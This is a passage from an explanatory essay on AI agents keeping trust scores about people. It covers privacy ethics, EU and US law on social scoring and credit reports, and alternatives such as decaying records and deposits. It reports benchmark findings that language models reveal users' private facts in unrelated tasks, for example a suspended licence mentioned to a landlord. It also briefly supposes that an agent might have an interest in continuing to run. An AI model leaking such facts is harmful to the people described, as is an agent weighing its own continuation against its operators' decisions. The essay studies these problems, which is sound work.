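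Nguyen thinks people are vulnerable to this because a clear number has an advantage both in private reasoning and in justifying a choice to others. They stop adjusting their values to their own experience and, as Nguyen puts it, buy them "off the rack". This can harm even someone with an excellent score. Suppose the bicycle seller went into business to provide students with cheap repaired bikes. These bikes break more often and bring complaints, so to keep a 4.9 rating, the seller might stop offering them.

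But a score sometimes improves how people behave, which is the purpose of a reputation system. A seller who never cared about packing loses no rich value by packing well for the sake of a rating, and the buyer gets a straight wheel either way. Nguyen's worry is more convincing when people already had good reasons of their own and the score measures only part of what they were doing.

A score can't change the values of people who don't know about it. The city scores that few Chinese residents had heard of probably changed few people's values, and a seller won't start trying to raise a score that one agent keeps private. But people can't challenge a secret score, and it gives strangers no reason to behave well. A private score may be more dangerous to the agent's own principal. Someone who keeps seeing a friend listed as "Ben: 0.62" may start to judge the friendship by Ben's punctuality.

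### Can a belief wrong someone?

Basu and Schroeder (2018), in *Doxastic Wronging*, argue that people can wrong others just by what they believe about them. In their best-known example, someone who has struggled with alcohol has been sober for eight months. At a reception, another guest spills wine on this person's sleeve. At home, their spouse smells the wine and concludes that they are drinking again. Basu and Schroeder reason as follows:

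1. The sober person feels hurt by the belief, and feels owed an apology for it.
2. It wouldn't be enough for the spouse to apologise for failing to ask first, or for letting the belief show, while continuing to hold it.
3. The belief itself therefore wrongs the sober person.

In *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, Enoch and Spectre reply by changing the example. Suppose the spouse goes from 10% to 80% confident that the drinking has started again, without forming a belief. The sober person would be hurt in much the same way. But the smell of wine is evidence, and a rational person raises their estimate in response. If doing so wronged someone, morality would require people to ignore what they had learned. Enoch and Spectre conclude that any wrong lies in something connected to the belief, such as failing to hear an explanation or ending the relationship, rather than in the belief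 itself.

Quanbeck's *Belief, Blame, and Inquiry* defends the idea that beliefs can wrong people but agrees that a rational probability cannot. On this view, believing something can amount to blame and, unlike assigning it a probability, settles the question.

It is doubtful whether software has beliefs in the relevant sense, but the distinction is useful for designing its records. An agent that writes "the seller is dishonest" treats the question as settled and blames the seller. Recording a beta estimate of 0.33 does neither, and the next good delivery will raise the estimate, so a number can be fairer than words in this respect. But if the agent never buys from anyone below 0.50, the question is settled in practice, because the seller can't supply new evidence. Even if no belief can wrong anyone, a buyer may have treated the seller badly if the buyer's agent condemned the seller without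 asking about the courier.

### A duty to forget

Basu (2022), in *The Importance of Forgetting*, extends the argument to memory. People have a fundamental interest in shaping who they are and how they appear to others. They also change, which is harder when others hold on to old stories about them. Basu concludes that people sometimes have a duty to forget. For example, early juvenile courts in the United States destroyed young people's records so that they could start adult life with a clean slate. Old information also becomes a less reliable guide to what someone is like now, which is a practical reason to let it go.

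Basu distinguishes three ways of forgetting:

- **No-trace forgetting** erases the information completely.
- **Archival forgetting** leaves it somewhere out of the way, like an email on the 137th page of an inbox.
- **Siloing** keeps it but walls it off, so that it plays no part in other judgements.

Mario Costeja González objected that Google searches for his name brought up old newspaper notices about the forced sale of his home over debts he had since settled. In 2014 a European court allowed the notices to stay online but ordered Google to remove its links to them.

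One objection to a duty to forget is that nobody can forget on command. Basu answers that people have some indirect control, because memories fade if nobody dwells on them. The objection is weaker for software, since an operator can delete a record or keep it out of a particular decision, provided no copies have spread. If this duty exists, the operators of agents have less excuse than other people for failing to meet it.

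The objection that forgetting may harm someone else is harder to answer. Basu accepts that stronger reasons can outweigh the duty, as when a whistleblower reveals misconduct the public should know about. Basu also allows that some crimes, even by juveniles, perhaps should never be forgotten, and that people may have a right to have past injustices known. A buyer can reasonably forget that one bicycle arrived late, but if a seller has kept deposits from 20 people and delivered nothing, forgetting that puts the next buyer at risk.

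### What victims and later customers can claim

The 21st customer has done nothing wrong, and an agent that remembers the earlier frauds could easily warn them. The seller chose to commit fraud, so it seems unfair to protect the seller's fresh start by putting at risk a stranger who has no say in it.

Honest sellers also lose money if nobody keeps track of who cheats. Suppose a good bicycle is worth $500 to a buyer, and one seller in ten takes the money and sends nothing. A buyer who can't tell the sellers apart gets $450 worth of bicycle on average and won't pay more than that. Each honest seller can lose up to $50 per sale because of the cheats. In Friedman and Resnick's model, newcomers could earn better treatment over time, but if agents kept no records, everyone would remain a newcomer. Buyers might then fall back on prejudice, as Airbnb hosts did with guests who had no reviews.

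An agent also has a duty to its principal, which is a good reason to remember how a seller behaved but a poor reason to publish it. A purchasing manager who forgot which suppliers had let the company down would be negligent, and so would an agent that paid the same cheat twice. The manager may keep notes on a supplier and stop ordering from them, but should not call the supplier's landlord about it.

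Nissenbaum's theory partly supports keeping and sharing records. It contains no presumption against sharing information, because social life depends on such sharing. It may even support telling public health officials about a contagious patient against the patient's wishes, since preventing disease is one of medicine's purposes. Markets also benefit from preventing fraud, so warning other buyers about a seller can be appropriate even if the seller objects.

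All these claims assume that the record is accurate. If an agent avoids an honest seller by mistake, it harms the seller and does nothing for later customers. The case for keeping a record is therefore much stronger when fraud has been proven than when a fraud detection system has flagged it, because those flags may be wrong most of the time.

### Is an agent's estimate like a person's memory?

People keep track of one another's reliability all the time. Someone who lends tools to the neighbours remembers who brought them back late, and nobody calls that social scoring. If an agent's trust estimate is no different, the objections to it would also apply to this everyday habit.

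The most obvious difference is that records don't fade. Basu quotes a man with hyperthymesia, which leaves him unable to forget, as saying he has to "genuinely learn to forgive". An agent could recall the bent wheel just as exactly in ten years. But shopkeepers have long kept lasting records of which customers pay late. Exact recall can also help the person remembered. A buyer who receives 90 good parcels and then a broken one may think only of the broken one, while a record includes all 91. A bigger worry is that a mistaken note lasts as long as an accurate one.

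Scale makes a bigger difference. In *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum (2007) compares a toll collector who takes cash, and may vaguely remember a car's colour, with an electronic system that identifies every vehicle and stores the record permanently in a central database. She makes a similar point about shopping carts. For privacy, ten people each seeing what is in your cart on a different day is not the same as one party recording it. An agent that buys from a seller twice a year is much like the toll collector, while a company that combines the memories of a million agents has something more like the database.

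Keeping each agent's records private doesn't prevent shared misjudgments, because agents that run on the same model may judge people alike. If they all misread a seller's blunt messages as a sign of dishonesty, the seller loses all the agents' principals as customers, much as if the agents had shared one record. Real agents won't agree completely, because they have different instructions and past dealings. Human prejudice can be widespread too, but someone misjudged by one person can usually hope that the next will see things differently.

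The last difference is who controls the record. A neighbour's memory stays in the neighbour's head, whereas the company that supplies an agent often stores its records and can change how the agent uses them. Data can also pass to a new owner when one company buys another, and Nissenbaum notes that nearly all privacy policies allow this. A seller who doesn't mind one buyer remembering a late parcel may well object to a large company keeping a record of it.

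A trust estimate is therefore much like a shopkeeper's notebook if one agent keeps it for one principal, uses it only for the same kind of dealing, and doesn't let the company that supplies the agent read it or combine it with others. Without these limits, it is much less like human memory. Company control seems to be the most important difference, because a company with access to the records could combine those of a million agents into one database just by changing its software.

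### Scoring agents instead of people

Some of these objections don't apply to scores on software agents. An agent has no youthful mistakes to be held against it, and blacklisting a faulty one is more like recalling a product than punishing a person. But a low score can still hurt a person who trades through that agent or the developer who built it.

Small developers could suffer even if their agents have never done anything wrong. Suppose a marketplace recommends only agents with a beta estimate of at least 0.95. A new agent needs 18 good dealings in a row to reach it. A large company's agent might manage that in an hour, but an agent that gets one job a week would need more than four months. If the threshold were 0.99, the slower agent would need 98 good dealings, which would take nearly two years. And a new agent may struggle to get even one job a week if the marketplace never recommends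 it.

Citron and Pasquale's demand for testing and appeals is therefore also relevant to businesses, especially if the marketplace sells its own agents and profits from keeping rivals out. A company doesn't have a private life, but its owners and workers can lose their income.

Some agents may also have interests of their own, now or in the future, though nobody has a reliable way to tell. If an agent had an interest in continuing to run, a false low score that led its operator to delete it would harm the agent as well as the operator, and the agent might have some claim to a fair hearing. Basu's argument for forgetting would be harder to apply, because a person usually changes over years, while an operator can change an agent's character in a minute by editing its prompt.

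## Where does the law separate trust assessment from prohibited scoring?

The landlord's decision seemed wrong mainly because the landlord judged a tenant by a bicycle rating. EU law bans some scoring for much the same reason. Whether the ban applies depends largely on how people are treated because of their scores, so a rating that is legal in a bicycle market can be illegal when someone uses it to choose tenants. Data-protection law also regulates the records themselves. The United States has no general ban on scoring by private companies, but a 1970 law regulates businesses that gather information about people's reputations and pass it on.

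### The EU ban, element by element

Article 5(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide the ban into three conditions, all of which must be met:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system evaluates or classifies people "over a certain period of time", based on their social behaviour or on personal characteristics that it knows, infers or predicts.
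3. The score leads, or could lead, to bad treatment. This treatment must either take place in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.

A score can be a number, a ranking or a label, so 0.33 and "unreliable seller" both count. Social behaviour includes business conduct, such as whether someone pays their debts, and sending a bicycle late would almost certainly qualify. Personal characteristics include income, health and reliability.

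The time requirement is harder to meet. The European Commission says it suggests that a one-off rating of behaviour in a single, very specific setting isn't enough, although authorities should watch for attempts to use such ratings to get around the ban. Twenty ratings collected over a year would probably meet the requirement, but a single rating for one bicycle might not.

Singling someone out for an extra inspection counts as bad treatment even if it causes them no loss, and giving other people priority for housing can count too. If an official combines a trustworthiness score with their own assessment, the ban can still apply as long as the score plays a sufficiently important role. The ban also covers using a score that another organisation produced, so a landlord could break the law by relying on someone else's.

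The ban applies to scoring by companies as well as public authorities, but it protects only natural persons (human beings). It therefore protects a private seller but generally not a bicycle shop that trades as a company. The European Commission makes an exception when a score on a company sums up its employees' behaviour and directly affects them. By the same reasoning, a score on an AI agent that works for one person might count as a score on that person, but this is untested.

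### Which data are relevant?

The guidelines give examples on both sides of the line. The permitted ones all assume that the scoring also complies with other laws.

| Purpose | Prohibited | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Finding welfare fraud | Using a spouse's nationality, an internet connection or behaviour on social platforms | Using lawfully collected data that are relevant to the benefit |
| Deciding on loans | Using unrelated personal characteristics to decide on a housing loan | Using income, expenses and debts |
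| Pricing insurance | Using spending data from a bank to set life insurance premiums | Raising a driver's premium in proportion to recorded speeding |
| Responding to conduct | Withdrawing public benefits over late library books or too little volunteering | Giving shoppers who rarely return goods faster refunds |

Companies can also screen their customers for financial fraud if they use objectively relevant data, such as transactions and past history, and respond proportionately. One of the prohibited examples closely follows the Dutch childcare benefits affair. The European Commission considers such a system unlawful because it uses data unrelated to fraud, such as dual nationality, and because its treatment of parents is disproportionate.

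Data can apparently help with prediction and still not be relevant. In another example of prohibited scoring, a public labour agency takes account of chronic diseases and addiction when it scores people to decide who gets help finding work. Both can make it harder to find a job, yet the European Commission sees no apparent connection between such data and the agency's purpose. So a landlord probably couldn't justify using bicycle ratings just by showing that careless packers miss the rent slightly more often.

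What makes data relevant is less clear. The European Commission looks at the purpose of the evaluation, where the data came from and, in most cases, what people could reasonably expect. This approach is close to Nissenbaum's theory of privacy and has the same weakness, since expectations can change as a practice spreads. The results can also be hard to predict. The ban may cover a system that watches people in refugee camps to work out who might abscond, but not one that uses their behaviour there to decide on resettlement.

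Article 5(1)(d) contains a related ban on using only a person's profile or personality traits to predict that they will commit a crime. The European Commission applies both bans to a tax authority that uses double nationality, birthplace and number of children to look for criminal tax offences.

### How firmly the ban applies

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The European Commission describes the ban on social scoring as broad, but says that authorities should interpret all the Act's bans narrowly because breaking them carries the highest fines. These fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

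Anyone who suspects a violation can complain to a national authority. If it investigates, the companies that supply and use the system have to show that the scoring is justified. The authorities have had these powers since August 2025, but *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, found that nobody had announced any enforcement of the social scoring ban.

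Some scoring that the ban doesn't cover still counts as high-risk under the AI Act, including credit scoring and AI that decides who gets essential public benefits. Companies will have to manage the risks of these systems, check their data and provide human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Rating bicycle sellers isn't on the high-risk list, and neither are private landlords' checks on tenants.

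In the meantime, the EU's Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to use relevant and accurate financial information, and bars them from using health data or information from social networks. The European Commission says that scoring by traders can also break consumer law if it treats customers unfairly.

The AI Act's duties for users don't apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The European Commission treats an activity as professional if someone regularly makes money from it, so someone buying a bicycle for themselves is exempt, but a landlord who collects rent every month probably isn't. In both cases, the company that supplies the agent must not market a system that is reasonably likely to be used in a prohibited way, and it must take feasible steps against foreseeable misuse.

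### Rules for the record itself

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, can apply to a record even if nobody uses it against the person it describes. Opinions count as personal data too. The Court of Justice held in 2017 that an examiner's comments on an exam paper were the candidate's personal data. A buyer's comments on a seller are very likely the seller's personal data as well.

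Anyone who keeps such a record needs a legal basis for it, such as a legitimate interest in avoiding fraud that outweighs the seller's interests. They must also collect the data for a specific purpose and not later use it in a way incompatible with that purpose. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that moving data into an unrelated context to score someone may break this rule. The landlord could therefore violate the GDPR even if the scoring doesn't meet all the conditions of the AI Act's ban.

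Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

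In 2023, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, even when the company that produces the score doesn't decide who gets a loan. The case concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA, whose score a lender had relied on to refuse someone a loan. Otherwise, the borrower could be left without an explanation, because the lender can't explain the score and the agency wouldn't have to. The same rule might apply to a registry of sellers' ratings if landlords' agents relied on it heavily enough, but the court has considered only credit scores.

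A second case concerned how much explanation people can demand. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court ruled in 2025 that the customer was entitled to meaningful information about the procedures and principles behind the score. It added that a complicated formula isn't enough, because the customer has to be able to understand which data were used and how. If the agency wants to protect a trade secret, it has to show the information to an authority or court, which then decides how much the customer can see.

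A company that used the beta formula could easily meet this standard by telling the seller that one damaged bicycle had lowered their score and that one good delivery would restore it. It would be much harder to explain why a language model had written "unreliable" after reading 40 messages.

People can generally ask for a copy of their data and have mistakes corrected. Whoever makes a correction must pass it on to everyone who received the data, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. This would help the seller whose complaint record had spread from agent to agent, but only if each agent had recorded where it sent the complaint. Facts, such as a delivery date, are also easier to correct than opinions.

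### Are a personal agent's notes exempt?

The GDPR doesn't apply to people who process data for "purely personal or household" activities. An address book is the standard example. No court appears to have decided whether the exemption covers notes that a personal AI agent keeps about other people, but three older judgments give some guidance:

- In 2003, the Court of Justice refused the exemption to a Swedish church volunteer who had described her colleagues on a public web page, because an unlimited number of people could read it.
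- In 2014, it refused the exemption to a Czech homeowner whose security camera also filmed the street.
- In 2018, it refused the exemption to Jehovah's Witnesses who kept notes on the people they visited, as an aid to memory for later visits. Their preaching extended beyond their private lives.

The last case is the closest to an agent's memory, since the notes were private and the people in them usually didn't know about them. The important difference is purpose. Buying a bicycle for one's own use is an ordinary household activity, so a buyer whose agent keeps a note for the next purchase has a good argument for the exemption, while a courier firm buying bicycles has none. Sending the note to a public registry would also take it outside the exemption, as the web page case shows. Sharing it with a few friends' agents falls somewhere between keeping it private and publishing it.

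Even if the buyer is exempt, the company that stores the agent's memory may not be, because the GDPR applies to those who provide the means for personal or household processing. In the Jehovah's Witnesses case, the court also held the religious community jointly responsible for the notes because it had organised and encouraged the preaching, even though it might never have seen the notes. A seller might therefore be able to ask an AI company for notes that the seller couldn't demand from the buyer. Answering that request would expose part of the buyer's private memory, so the company would have to weigh the seller's rights against the buyer's.

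In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, in a separate bill from the one that delayed the high-risk duties. The proposal would clarify that a company can fully automate a decision that is necessary for a contract, even if a human could have made it. It would also let companies refuse requests from people who abuse the right to access their data for purposes other than protecting it. This could make it harder for a seller to get a rating in order to sue over it. The proposal would not change the household exemption, and it has no effect unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

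### Reputation reports in the United States

The American Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) regulates much more than credit. Under the definitions in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the official text of the statute, a "consumer report" can contain information on someone's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living". The information must come from a consumer reporting agency and be used, or meant to be used, as a factor in deciding whether the person is eligible for credit, insurance, a job or certain other things. The statute also allows reports for a legitimate business need in a transaction that the consumer initiated, and an application to rent a flat fits that description.

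A consumer reporting agency is anyone who regularly gathers or evaluates information on people to supply consumer reports to others. The definition in govinfo includes those who work for fees, for dues or "on a cooperative nonprofit basis", so a free network where agents pool their ratings of people could qualify.

The FCRA's definition of a consumer report excludes reports that cover only the reporter's own dealings with the person. A buyer's agent is therefore not supplying a consumer report when it reports that a seller delivered its bicycle late. A service that collects a thousand such reports and gives them to landlords doesn't qualify for this exclusion, because it is reporting other people's dealings.

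The intended use also matters. A service that supplies ratings only to shoppers is probably not covered, because shoppers use them to choose what to buy, not to decide whether a seller is eligible for a loan, a job or a home. But the service's operator can't rely on a disclaimer. In 2012, the data broker Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle Federal Trade Commission charges that it had marketed people's profiles to employers without following the FCRA. Spokeo had told customers not to use the profiles that way, but the agency considered this insufficient.

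An agency must follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible, and it must investigate when someone disputes a report. A landlord who turns down an applicant because of a report has to tell the applicant and name the agency. The bicycle seller might first learn that the rating existed from this notice.

### The Eightfold case

A pending lawsuit against Eightfold AI, whose software helps employers assess job applicants, may show how far the FCRA reaches. Two applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, filed the *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* in a California state court. According to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026), they allege that Eightfold collects data from sources such as social media profiles and sells rankings of candidates, who get no chance to correct mistakes.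 The law firm Akin's summary, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), adds that the software allegedly labels people as a "team player" or an "introvert" before a human reads their applications.

According to the National Law Review, the applicants have to prove only that Eightfold compiled consumer reports without following the required procedures, not that the scores were wrong or biased. Each wilful violation carries damages of $100 to $1,000. If a court found one such violation for each of 100,000 applicants, Eightfold would owe between $10 million and $100 million.

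Eightfold denies the allegations. The case has moved to federal court, where the company asked the judge in April to dismiss it. Eightfold argued that it makes software for employers' internal use and isn't a consumer reporting agency, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). In a July reply, the latest step reported, it added that it doesn't compile files on applicants from third-party sources or sell reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026).

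The source of the data could matter a lot. The law firm ZwillGen suggests that if most of it came from the applicants, a court might see them as controlling what the software assesses. If the applicants win on this point, companies like Eightfold might have to let applicants dispute their scores, and employers might have to warn applicants before rejecting them because of a score. Built In, a technology news site, reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau advised in 2024 that the FCRA covered algorithmic scores in hiring, but withdrew this guidance in 2025.

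A ruling for Eightfold wouldn't necessarily protect a service that shares agents' ratings. Eightfold argues that it helps each employer analyse information the employer already has. That defence would work well for an agent that keeps private notes for one principal, but badly for a registry, whose purpose is to share information about dealings with people who had no part in them.

### Texas, UNESCO and China

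Texas has banned social scoring since 1 January 2026. Its ban is worded much like the EU's and covers the same two kinds of bad treatment, but adds a third, violations of constitutional or other legal rights. It applies only to government bodies that use an AI system intending to assign a social score. A city housing office in Texas that used bicycle ratings to choose tenants might therefore violate the ban, but a private landlord would not.

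UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, takes a broader position in its 2021 *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which calls on countries not to use AI systems for social scoring or mass surveillance. All 193 countries that were members at the time adopted it, including China, but it isn't binding and doesn't define social scoring. Countries can therefore endorse it and still disagree about whether their own systems count as social scoring.

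China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, gives people some rights that resemble those in the GDPR. Companies that automate decisions must be transparent and may not offer customers unreasonably different prices or other terms. People can demand an explanation of a decision that has a major effect on them, and can refuse such a decision if it was made only by a machine. The law exempts people who handle information for personal or family affairs. However, these rules do not end the joint punishment that makes China's blacklists troubling, because other laws and regulations authorise many of the penalties.

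### The bicycle case, step by step

Suppose the buyer and the seller are both private individuals, and the buyer's agent keeps a note of the late delivery. The EU's scoring ban doesn't apply, because the agent has neither evaluated the seller nor treated them badly. The FCRA doesn't apply either, because the agent hasn't told anyone. The buyer can probably rely on the GDPR's household exemption. The main uncertainty is whether the seller could demand a copy of the note from the company that stores the agent's memory.

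The agent then trusts the seller less and asks for tracked shipping. This is unfavourable treatment in the EU's sense, but it is in the same context and is a mild response to a real problem. Even refusing to buy from the seller again would almost always be lawful, because one lost sale is not a significant effect under Article 22. The legal position is less certain if one company's agents shop for 40% of buyers and all avoid the same seller. Someone who sells bicycles for a living could argue that this was a single automated decision with a serious effect, made by a company that can't claim the household exemption.

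More rules apply once the agent sends a rating to others. In the EU, the buyer loses the household exemption if the rating is public, and would need a legal reason for publishing it. Warning other buyers about fraud is a good reason, but the seller could ask for corrections. In the United States, the FCRA still doesn't cover the agent's report of its own purchase. Defamation law applies in both places if the rating is false.

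The status of an agent's rating under the AI Act is unsettled. The European Commission distinguishes social scoring from ordinary user ratings, such as those of drivers or holiday hosts, because these only add up the scores individual humans gave. An agent's rating isn't a human's score, even if the agent gives it on a human's behalf. A registry of agents' ratings may therefore count as AI scoring where a registry of human ratings would not. That alone wouldn't make it illegal, because buyers who use the ratings to choose a bicycle seller are using them in the context where they were given.

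The landlord's agent has the weakest legal position. The landlord earns money from the flat, so he or she probably can't claim to be acting privately. The seller is a natural person, and selling bicycles has no apparent connection with paying rent. If the agent relied on a score built from a year of ratings, the refusal would closely match the EU's definition of social scoring. The European Commission's examples of prohibited scoring include a government system in which people with low scores have difficulty renting apartments.

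But the landlord's agent found only one rating of one delivery, which may not count as an evaluation over a period of time. A seller who delivered one bicycle late could then have less protection under the ban than a seller who delivered 20 late, even though one late delivery is a weaker reason to turn someone down. The ban also wouldn't apply if the landlord read the rating and turned the seller down without using AI to assess them.

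The GDPR would probably help the seller more. Losing a home is very likely a significant effect, so a fully automated refusal would need to qualify for an exception in Article 22. Using the rating this way would also be hard to reconcile with the reason for collecting it. Even if the landlord made the final choice, the seller could cite the SCHUFA judgment to argue that the registry had in effect decided. No court has applied that judgment to ratings of this kind.

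In the United States, the result depends on who supplied the rating. If a service regularly gave landlords such ratings, the FCRA would probably apply, and the seller could dispute the report. If the landlord's agent found the buyer's own review on a public website, the FCRA probably wouldn't apply, and the landlord might not have to tell the seller about the review. A landlord covered by the GDPR would normally have to tell the seller about the rating within a month of obtaining it, or when first contacting the seller if that came sooner.

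## What could an agent keep instead of a lasting score?

The bicycle seller lost a flat because a rating was kept after the sale and reached someone who wasn't buying a bicycle. An agent can protect its principal with much less than a lasting score. It can keep a narrower record or give evidence less weight as it ages. Sometimes it needs no record, because the seller can put up a deposit or show proof from someone else.

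### Facts about one kind of dealing

The simplest alternative to a score is a note kept for one purpose, such as "Bicycle due Tuesday, came Friday, wheel bent, cause unknown. Use only when buying goods by post." The agent reads the note only when it shops. This protects the buyer about as well as a score would, and it leaves open the possibility that the courier was at fault rather than the seller.

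*The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for agent markets on blockchains, similarly recommends giving a software agent a separate reputation for each type of task, since it may be good at reviewing code and bad at creative writing. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, also see advantages in a portfolio of signed statements about particular skills, because an agent could improve a general record by accepting only easy jobs.

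Narrow records contain less evidence. Suppose a seller has made 20 good deliveries, five each of bicycles, lamps, books and phones. The beta estimate is 0.95 if the agent counts them all but 0.86 if it counts only bicycles, so an experienced seller looks more like a newcomer. Someone has to decide how narrow each record should be. A seller who packs lamps well probably packs bicycles well too, but we can't assume the same of someone who pays their rent.

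### Can models keep information in its setting?

A purpose limit works only if the agent follows it. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) uses Nissenbaum's theory of privacy to test how well models handle what they remember about their users. The test used ten invented people, each with about 147 facts on matters such as health, money and legal trouble, and about 46 tasks, such as negotiating a lease with a landlord. For each task, the model saw all the facts about the person and wrote a message.

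GPT-5 first labeled which facts were necessary for each task and which were inappropriate to share. It did this from the viewpoints of three kinds of people, ranging from very private to unconcerned about privacy, and Mireshghallah and colleagues used only the labels on which all three agreed. Each model then wrote five messages per task. The table shows the share of facts that each model revealed at least once in a task where they were inappropriate, and the share of necessary facts that it included.

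| Model | Facts revealed inappropriately | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 47% |
| Qwen3-32B | 69% | 58% |

The middle column is a worst case, because a fact counts as leaked even if it appears only once. A fact with a 1% chance of leaking in any one message has a 63% chance of leaking at least once in 100 messages. GPT-5 had leaked 0.1% of the facts after one task, 9.6% after 40, and 25.1% once it had tried each task five times. An assistant that people use every day for years would have many more chances to leak them.

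Some of the leaks were serious. One message to a landlord about lease terms mentioned that the user's nursing licence had been suspended. Another, to a bank's loan officer, included details of the applicant's weight loss.

Stricter privacy instructions made GPT-5 leak less, but it also left out more of what the task needed. Letting a Qwen model reason before answering reduced leaks with almost no loss of needed information. Leaks rose steadily as Mireshghallah and colleagues added irrelevant private facts to the memory, which is a good reason to store less.

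These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) also reports that many of the dataset's memories make sense only alongside others and that a large part of its published labels is missing. But *CI-Work*, a test of workplace agents, found a similar pattern. The agents broke the norms of the setting in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases, and more useful agents often leaked more. Training can make things worse too. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned for helpfulness may volunteer an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

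CIMemories tests facts about the user, so it doesn't show how a model would treat notes about a seller. But it suggests that a label such as "use only for shopping" is weak protection if the model can read the note while doing something else. The software could instead store notes in separate compartments and open only the one the task requires. However, a note about "his girlfriend" means little if the earlier note that identifies him is in a closed compartment.

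### Records that fade

An agent can also give old evidence less weight. If it multiplies all its past counts by 0.9 each week before adding new ones, a bad mark keeps about 35% of its original weight after ten weeks and about 10% after 22. The economic model of agent markets in *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) uses the same kind of declining weights to measure how much recent evidence supports an agent's reputation.

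Fading helps people who reform. Suppose a seller cheats five buyers in one week and then makes one good delivery every week. The seller needs 23 good deliveries to reach a score of 0.80 under the ordinary beta formula, but only 14 with fading.

Unfortunately, it also helps a seller who cheats every twentieth buyer. At one sale a week, the first ten frauds together count as only 0.15 of a bad delivery just before the eleventh, and the seller's score has climbed back to 0.90. A seller who never cheats can't do much better, because good deliveries fade too. At one sale a week, that seller's score can never rise above 0.92, so a marketplace that recommended only sellers above 0.95 would never recommend them.

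The agent could let proven fraud fade more slowly than late parcels. With a factor of 0.99, the same ten frauds would still weigh as much as 3.9 bad deliveries, and a single fraud would take more than four years to shrink to a tenth. The agent would need good evidence of fraud before using the slower rate.

The agent also has to choose what makes a record fade. If a record fades with time alone, a cheat can wait it out, but if it fades only with new dealings, a reformed seller whom everybody avoids will never recover.

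### Deposits and escrow

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes reputation as a kind of collateral, something valuable that a party stands to lose by cheating. A stranger has no reputation to lose but can put up money instead.

Suppose a seller asks $500 for a bicycle that cost them $450. An honest sale earns $50, while taking the money without sending the bicycle earns $500, so cheating pays $450 more. If the seller first leaves a deposit of more than $450 with a neutral third party, and is certain to lose it by cheating, honesty pays better. The buyer's agent doesn't need to know anything about the seller's past. Cheats also can't get around this by changing names, because every name needs its own deposit.

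Third parties make mistakes, however, so the deposit has to be larger:

deposit = extra gain from cheating / (chance that a cheat loses it − chance that an honest seller loses it)

If the third party catches 90% of cheats but wrongly blames 2% of honest sellers, the deposit must be at least $511. An honest seller then loses about $10 per sale on average through wrong verdicts, which is a fifth of the profit.

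Gatta and colleagues' formula includes the cost of tying up money. If this cost is 5% of the deposit for each sale and the third party never errs, the deposit has to be $474, which costs an honest seller $24 of the $50 profit. If a cheat had to spend $100 to start again under a new name, a deposit of $368 would be enough. The formula leaves out future business, which gives sellers a further reason to be honest. But Gatta and colleagues point out that a good reputation brings a seller more money to steal, so the deposit should grow with the amount buyers entrust to the seller.

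Deposits exclude people who can't pay them. A seller with ten sales in progress would need $4,740 in spare cash, which is easy for a large shop and perhaps impossible for someone who repairs bicycles at home. A lender could advance the money but would want to know whether the seller was reliable, so the lender might start keeping the scores instead. Tomašev and colleagues warn of a similar danger, that safety becomes "a luxury good" for users who can't afford well-checked services, and call for a minimum level of reliability for everyone. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring deposits only for high-consequence tasks, which would leave small trades open to poorer sellers.

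With escrow, the third party holds the buyer's payment until the bicycle arrives. The seller needs no deposit but waits longer for the money, and a dishonest buyer can claim that a good wheel arrived bent. ERC-8183, an Ethereum proposal from February 2026, applies this to agents. A client pays into escrow, the provider submits the work, and both rely on an evaluator to decide whether to release the payment or refund it.

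Tomašev and colleagues combine escrow with deposits from both sides. The worker puts up a deposit before starting, and the contract treats the job as successful unless the client objects within a fixed period and puts up a matching deposit. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money. The matching deposit discourages false complaints, but a buyer who has just spent $500 on a damaged bicycle may not have the money for one.

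### Contracts and insurance

Agents can also agree in advance to compensate each other, and such contracts worked far better than reputation in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose the players agree that a lone defector gives the other 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 1 point instead of 3, while cooperating earns 2, so each player does better by cooperating, whoever the other is.

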